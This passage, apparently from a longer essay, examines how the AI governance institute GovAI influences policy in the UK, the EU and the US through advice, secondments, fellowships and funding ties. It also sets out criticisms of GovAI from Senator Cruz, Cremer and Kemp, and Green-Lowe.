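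The memos may have been more influential than the comments, because GovAI wrote them while ministers were deciding what to do. They are also much harder to classify, because the annual report doesn't indicate whether they set out several options or argued for one. The individual-views rule is little help to outsiders, who don't know who wrote the memos or what views they contain.

In October 2024, GovAI ran a workshop on the UK's planned AI bill with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that had published *Future Proof*. In April 2025, it moved its British office from Oxford to central London, partly to be nearer to policymakers, which helps with both informing and lobbying them. One of its main pieces of UK work after the move was a long report on the country's approach to AI regulation, which gave a history of policy and proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI.

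### Helping to write the EU's code

Anderljung, a GovAI researcher, went beyond giving advice by helping to draft the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the part on systemic risk from 2024 into 2025.

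None of Pielke's roles describes Anderljung's work as vice-chair well. An issue advocate presses decision-makers from outside, while a vice-chair helps produce the text in a process the authorities set up. The closest step on the scale is advising at the decision-maker's request, but Anderljung had more direct influence than an ordinary adviser, whose recommendations an official can ignore. He had also already made public recommendations on the subject, which presumably helped qualify him for the job.

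The arrangement gave GovAI several roles in relation to the same rules. While Anderljung helped to draft the Code, his colleagues supplied research and expertise on the Act, particularly on systemic risk, and gave expert opinions on its scope through the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. GovAI researchers also gave AI companies feedback on their safety policies. For 2026, GovAI planned research on how companies can comply with new legal requirements, including the EU's. None of this is improper in itself, and few people understand the subject well enough to do the work. But a vice-chair who receives evidence from colleagues has more reason than usual to show how he weighed it against evidence from others.

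GovAI seems to have accepted that some of its European work aims to influence policy. A second-hand copy of its entry in the EU Transparency Register, dated 1 May 2024, lists three people who together spend the equivalent of about 1.1 full-time jobs on activities meant to influence the EU. GovAI had 25 people that month, so the full-time equivalent was between 4% and 5% of its staff. The entry predates Anderljung's work on the Code.

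GovAI's registration makes it difficult to maintain that it only informs policymakers. It does not show that GovAI lobbied in the American sense, because the EU's definition is broad enough to include answers to consultations. The small number of people involved suggests that influencing the EU was a sideline in early 2024.

### Advice to AI companies

GovAI also advises the companies that its proposed regulations would bind. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, in which a company defines the level of risk it considers unacceptable and explains how it will stay below it. GovAI researchers gave some of the companies feedback on their frameworks. In November 2024 GovAI and the UK's AI Security Institute held a conference on safety frameworks. It had 100 participants from companies, universities and civil society, and included presentations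 on 51 papers.

The research accompanying this advice was often demanding of companies. GovAI researchers designed a rubric for grading the frameworks, and Schuett argued that developers need an internal audit function to tell their boards about risky activities. In 2025 GovAI researchers studied how outsiders could check whether companies keep their commitments. They also raised concerns about policies that let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a risky model.

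In an interview, *Markus Anderljung on the AI Policy Landscape*, Anderljung suggested that people who want to influence companies find a problem the companies already have or will soon face, because a company is then more likely to want the help. Such help is advice in the ordinary sense, and none of the lobbying laws covers it because companies are not public officials.

Advice to companies can also affect public policy. Companies wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily, but by 2026 GovAI expected much of its work on frameworks to concern laws in California, New York and the EU. If legislators copy what leading companies already do, the people who helped design those practices have influenced the law without lobbying anyone.

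GovAI calls this research independent, but when it relaunched, its president, Dafoe, also led a team on AI strategy and governance at DeepMind, a leading developer. He remained on GovAI's advisory board until its 2024 reorganisation. At the time of the relaunch, GovAI pointed readers to a description of its approach to conflicts of interest. Its 2024 and 2025 reports did not name the companies that had received feedback on their frameworks. Publishing the names, and ideally the feedback, would let outsiders compare what GovAI tells companies privately with how it grades them in public.

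### A different agenda in Washington

GovAI had wanted a larger presence in Washington since at least 2023. That year, Garfinkel and Anderljung met policymakers there, and Korinek gave a written statement on AI and work to a US Senate forum. GovAI spent comparatively little time on the United States in 2024. In 2025 it hired two researchers to inform US policy and ran its first fellowship in Washington, and it planned to open an office there in 2026.

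GovAI's subjects had changed since the paper on frontier regulation. Its main US topics in 2025 were how to promote American AI exports, how to measure AI's effects on jobs, and how much data centres cost to build. In that year's report, Garfinkel asked how decision-makers could get valuable AI systems developed quickly and adopted widely, and then how they could protect the public from harm.

Of these studies, Amelia Michael's on data centres comes closest to purely informing policymakers. She compared the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and found similar totals. The United States had cheaper energy, a more favourable natural environment and an established industry, but higher construction costs and permit delays. Michael called her estimates provisional because public data were sparse and nobody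 had yet built a data centre of that size in the UAE. She suggested that American companies might be going there for other reasons, such as subsidies or to hedge against delays at home. A government could use her findings to argue for faster permits or for limits on building abroad, but the study's summary recommends neither. In Pielke's terms she was a science arbiter, although she seems to have answered a question already under discussion rather than one an official had asked her.

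Manning's work on jobs was nearer to advising, because it helped officials pursue a goal the government had already chosen. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told the Department of Labor to improve how it measured AI's effects on work, and Manning suggested ways to do so in a piece for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He also wrote an article for *The Republic Journal* that considered export promotion together with export controls, and GovAI followed it up by discussing export promotion with policymakers. GovAI did not report what the researchers asked for in those conversations, so it is unclear whether they were advising or advocating.

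A cynical reading is that GovAI stopped proposing regulation in Washington once the idea became unwelcome there. It was still proposing a regulator in the UK, and in 2025 one of its researchers published a general case for government supervision of frontier developers. A more generous reading is that advisers should help the government of the day with the questions it faces. Both can be true, because by adapting its agenda GovAI acted more like an adviser than a campaign for one policy, but also kept its access to an administration with different priorities. For 2026, GovAI planned to inform the implementation of the Action Plan and study American competitiveness in AI.

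## Staff moving into government, and the objections from both sides

GovAI also influences governments by supplying them with people. Dafoe had counted trained and well-placed junior staff among the valuable products of AI governance research. GovAI likewise said in its report for 2023 that half of its work was to "develop and place AI governance talent". Its next two reports kept "develop" but dropped "place", although its training programmes kept growing.

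An official who used to work at GovAI may still share its view of which risks matter most, even if she never speaks for it again. She also knows whom to call there when a minister needs an answer quickly. No lobbying law treats this as lobbying, because she is now an official whom lobbyists approach.

### Secondments

A secondee works inside a government for a time and then usually returns to their original employer. Anderljung, who had been GovAI's deputy director, was seconded to the UK Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, as a senior AI policy specialist. His biographies in GovAI's annual reports mention the secondment in one line, without dates or duties.

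In 2023, while the UK was preparing the first AI Safety Summit, GovAI lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to provide what it called "implementation capacity". In 2024, according to GovAI, some of its staff spent time at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Two more went to the strategic foresight unit of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. GovAI says the number of secondments rose in 2024 and 2025, but gives a figure only for the OECD.

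Governments have good reasons to accept this help, since they are short of people who understand AI and the host department can decide what a secondee works on. But GovAI was also dealing with the same bodies from outside. In 2024 it published papers on safety cases with the AI Security Institute and ran a survey with the OECD on risk thresholds for advanced AI. A secondee could help write a consultation that they might otherwise have answered.

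GovAI benefits too, since it offers secondments to visiting researchers who want policymaking experience. Outsiders could judge these arrangements better if they knew who paid the secondees and which policies they worked on. GovAI gave neither detail for its UK secondments in its report for 2025.

### Permanent moves

Jade Leung has risen furthest in government. According to BusinessCloud, she co-founded GovAI and was its head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020, when it was still part of FHI. She worked at OpenAI between 2021 and 2023, for part of that time as its governance lead, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She later became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute.

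In August 2025 she also became AI adviser to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. Under the terms in the government's notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute. In September 2026 she also became vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

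Four years before she began advising the prime minister, Leung had co-written the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, and she later co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. There is little evidence, however, that GovAI placed her in Downing Street. She had left GovAI about five years earlier and worked for OpenAI in between, so she could as easily be called OpenAI's representative. Her brief was also broader than GovAI's traditional concerns, as the government wanted her to help unlock AI's benefits and support economic growth as well as prepare for AI's effects.

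Jade Leung kept a connection to GovAI. Its staff page, *Jade Leung*, listed her as an affiliate and described her as the prime minister's adviser and the institute's chief technology officer. In November 2025 she and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, both spoke at a GovAI event in London. The affiliation may be only a courtesy to a co-founder, but GovAI does not explain there what it involves. GovAI should do so because it advises the government and has worked with her institute.

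Two GovAI managers went to Anthropic, one of them as chief of staff to its president. Former fellows and visiting researchers have joined the EU's AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, Google DeepMind and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. People who trained at GovAI therefore work for regulators, the companies they regulate and the think tanks that comment on both. This probably helps them understand each other, but it also means a minister who asks for a second opinion may get it from someone who learned the subject in the same place as the first adviser.

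### Running for Congress

Carrick Flynn, who had worked on FHI's governance programme, had argued in his 2017 essay for holding back from most AI policy proposals. In 2022 he ran for Congress in the Democratic primary for a new district in Oregon, with preventing pandemics as a main theme. A political action committee financed largely by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. He lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator.

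Flynn's candidacy was less of a reversal than it looks, because the plan in 2017 was for people to take positions of influence while the research continued. He did not run on behalf of FHI or GovAI, and US charities may not legally support candidates. His unsuccessful campaign was also more open than a secondment in one respect, because voters knew that he wanted power and could reject him, and campaign finance records showed who was funding him.

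### Fellowships

GovAI's largest training programme is a three-month fellowship. Fellows carry out a supervised research project of their choice, attend seminars and meet people in the field. Demand has grown extraordinarily fast:

| Year | Applications | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 74 or 81 |

The same GovAI report gives two figures for the number of fellows in 2025, 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training. The higher figure fits GovAI's statement that the programme grew by 125% in a year. On either count, fewer than one in 200 applicants got a place, compared with about one in 28 in 2023.

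GovAI also runs a part-time policy course, and planned to open one round in 2026 to staff of Congress and the executive branch. That round would reach government more directly than training people who may one day work there. When GovAI piloted the course in 2023, it described the subject as AI, its risks and the policy tools for reducing them. That is a reasonable syllabus, but a course on AI's benefits and the policy tools for spreading them would leave officials with different priorities.

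About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish, according to GovAI. Most of the rest are studying, in temporary posts or working in other fields, including AI safety. The 60% includes jobs in companies and think tanks, so it is not the share who enter government. GovAI attributes the figure only to "recent data".

GovAI's evidence that the fellowship caused these careers is weaker. In a 2024 survey, the average respondent estimated that the programme had sped up their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. People who enjoyed a programme and got a good job afterwards are likely to credit it, and may also be more likely to answer the survey. They cannot know what they would have done without it, and someone who beat hundreds of other applicants might well have found a job in the field anyway. The survey also did not measure whether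 the impact was good, since a successful push for a bad law would count as impact too.

GovAI could get a much better estimate of the programme's effect by following the applicants who only just missed a place than by asking the fellows. It has built a database of former fellows' careers and has thousands of unsuccessful applicants to compare them with.

### A small network with shared funders

In 2023, Laurie Clarke in the UK and Brendan Bordelon in the United States reported for Politico that a small network with shared funders was shaping AI policy. The objection is that its members advise governments, join them and train their staff without declaring themselves a lobby. Much of the network has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

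Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the funder that critics mention most. It was FHI's largest donor and, as of GovAI's report for 2023, GovAI's largest as well. GovAI was then about to receive a new commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of GovAI's costs for two years, with room for growth. A funder in that position can influence research without giving orders. It can choose to support people who already agree with it, and they may then hesitate to publish something that would disappoint it.

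GovAI has acknowledged the dependence, though more as a concern about financial resilience than about independence. In its 2023 report, it committed to finding a wider range of donors and expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024. A year later, it repeated the commitment and expected to make the hire in 2025. The 2025 report contains no such commitment and names no fundraiser among the new staff, although spending had tripled from $3.9 million in 2023.

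GovAI's named donors that year were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Many people also gave through online platforms. GovAI did not state how much each donor gave, so readers cannot tell whether its reliance on Coefficient Giving had fallen. All three organisations also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. Adding such donors protects GovAI if one of them withdraws, but does little to make it answerable to people with other priorities.

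Critics on opposing sides have objected to the funding. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, claimed in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's money had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As Fortune (2025) reported, he cited polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The gap is real but is poor evidence for his claim, because the two countries differ in their media, politics and recent economic history as well as in their exposure to American philanthropy. Fortune also printed a defence of the funding as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

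AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems, has almost the reverse complaint. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and ideology. Sacks's and AlgorithmWatch's views of whose interests the money serves are hard to reconcile, but both could be right that there is a lot of it and that it gives one set of concerns an advantage.

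### Senator Cruz's letter

The most specific accusation against GovAI came from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee. In a letter to the attorney general, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he argued that GovAI should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. He cited its comments to US agencies, its appearance at a Senate forum and its conference with the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). He also wrote that its staff had "personally lobbied policymakers in Washington".

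Cruz based his claim of lobbying on GovAI's annual report, in which GovAI wrote that Garfinkel and Anderljung "met with policymakers". The word "lobbied" was his. He may have been right, since a meeting can easily include a request to support a bill, but neither he nor GovAI recorded what the two men asked for.

The Act defines political activities far more broadly than US charity law defines lobbying. They include anything a person does to try to influence an American official "in any way" on policy. Most of GovAI's work in Washington would qualify, including the comments to agencies that charity law doesn't count as lobbying. But the Act applies only if the person is also acting for a foreign principal, for example at its request or under its control.

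Cruz was much less convincing on this half. He called GovAI the principal, although the Act requires the agent to register. He showed that GovAI's leaders lived in the UK and that it did research with a UK government body, but not that it took orders from the government. He described the American arm as a shell subsidiary, when GovAI had that year made the US charity the parent of the British company. He also overlooked the best evidence of closeness in the report he was citing, that GovAI had lent staff to a British ministry. Even that would not show that the ministry directed anything GovAI did in the United States.

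In reply, a spokesperson for the centre told FedScoop that GovAI was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). The statement denies the charge of foreign control but does not address whether the meetings in Washington were lobbying.

### Whose view of the future?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, the former FHI research scholar, and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that the study of existential risk rests on a moral outlook that few people share. They said this outlook combines hopes for radical technological progress with the view that today's decisions should give great weight to the vast number of people who might live in the future. They objected to a small and unusual group deciding for everyone which risks are worth taking, or which freedoms to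 give up to avoid them. They wanted the field to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from its ethics of the far future, recruit more widely and subject its policy recommendations to democratic checks.

The obvious reply is that elected governments provide the check. Experts are never representative of the public, and people don't expect epidemiologists to be. People can also want to prevent an AI-assisted epidemic without holding any view about the distant future. GovAI's research gives this reply some support. Its researchers have compiled data from more than 200 surveys of attitudes to AI, and in 2023 they reported that Americans and Europeans overwhelmingly agreed that AI needs careful management.

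This answers only part of the objection. People who agree that AI needs careful management can still disagree about whether a government should worry first about engineered viruses, lost jobs or police use of facial recognition, and experts have a good deal of influence over which comes first. Elections are also a weaker check when the officials who assess the advice come from the same programmes as the people who give it. Public surveys help, but governments would address the problem more directly by taking secondees and advisers from groups that disagree with GovAI, such as AlgorithmWatch.

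### Too much research, too little advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe made nearly the opposite criticism of the field. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for binding safety rules. In a series of posts in 2025, he argued that funders who worry about AI spend too much on research and too little on advocacy, because a good proposal achieves nothing unless somebody turns it into a bill and persuades legislators to vote for it. Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the question, since his own organisation had run short of money, but he also had direct experience of trying to do this advocacy.

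Green-Lowe's argument matters for GovAI's 2022 plan to leave most advocacy to others, because the plan works only if those others exist and can pay their staff. If he is right, GovAI's restraint has kept it out of lobbying but left some of its best proposals with no one to advocate for them.

Still, GovAI has fair reasons to hold back from advocacy. Governments invite it to lend staff and help draft rules partly because they do not regard it as a campaign group, and it might lose that access if it became one. Research can also change what advocates should ask for, as GovAI's later work on the limits of frontier regulation did. These reasons support GovAI remaining mainly a research institute, but they do not justify funders neglecting advocacy elsewhere, which was Green-Lowe's main complaint.

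GovAI seems to have moved some way towards his view of what the field lacks. For summer 2026 it planned a new fellowship track for work other than traditional research. It sought people with a range of backgrounds, including communications, fundraising and "issue advocacy".
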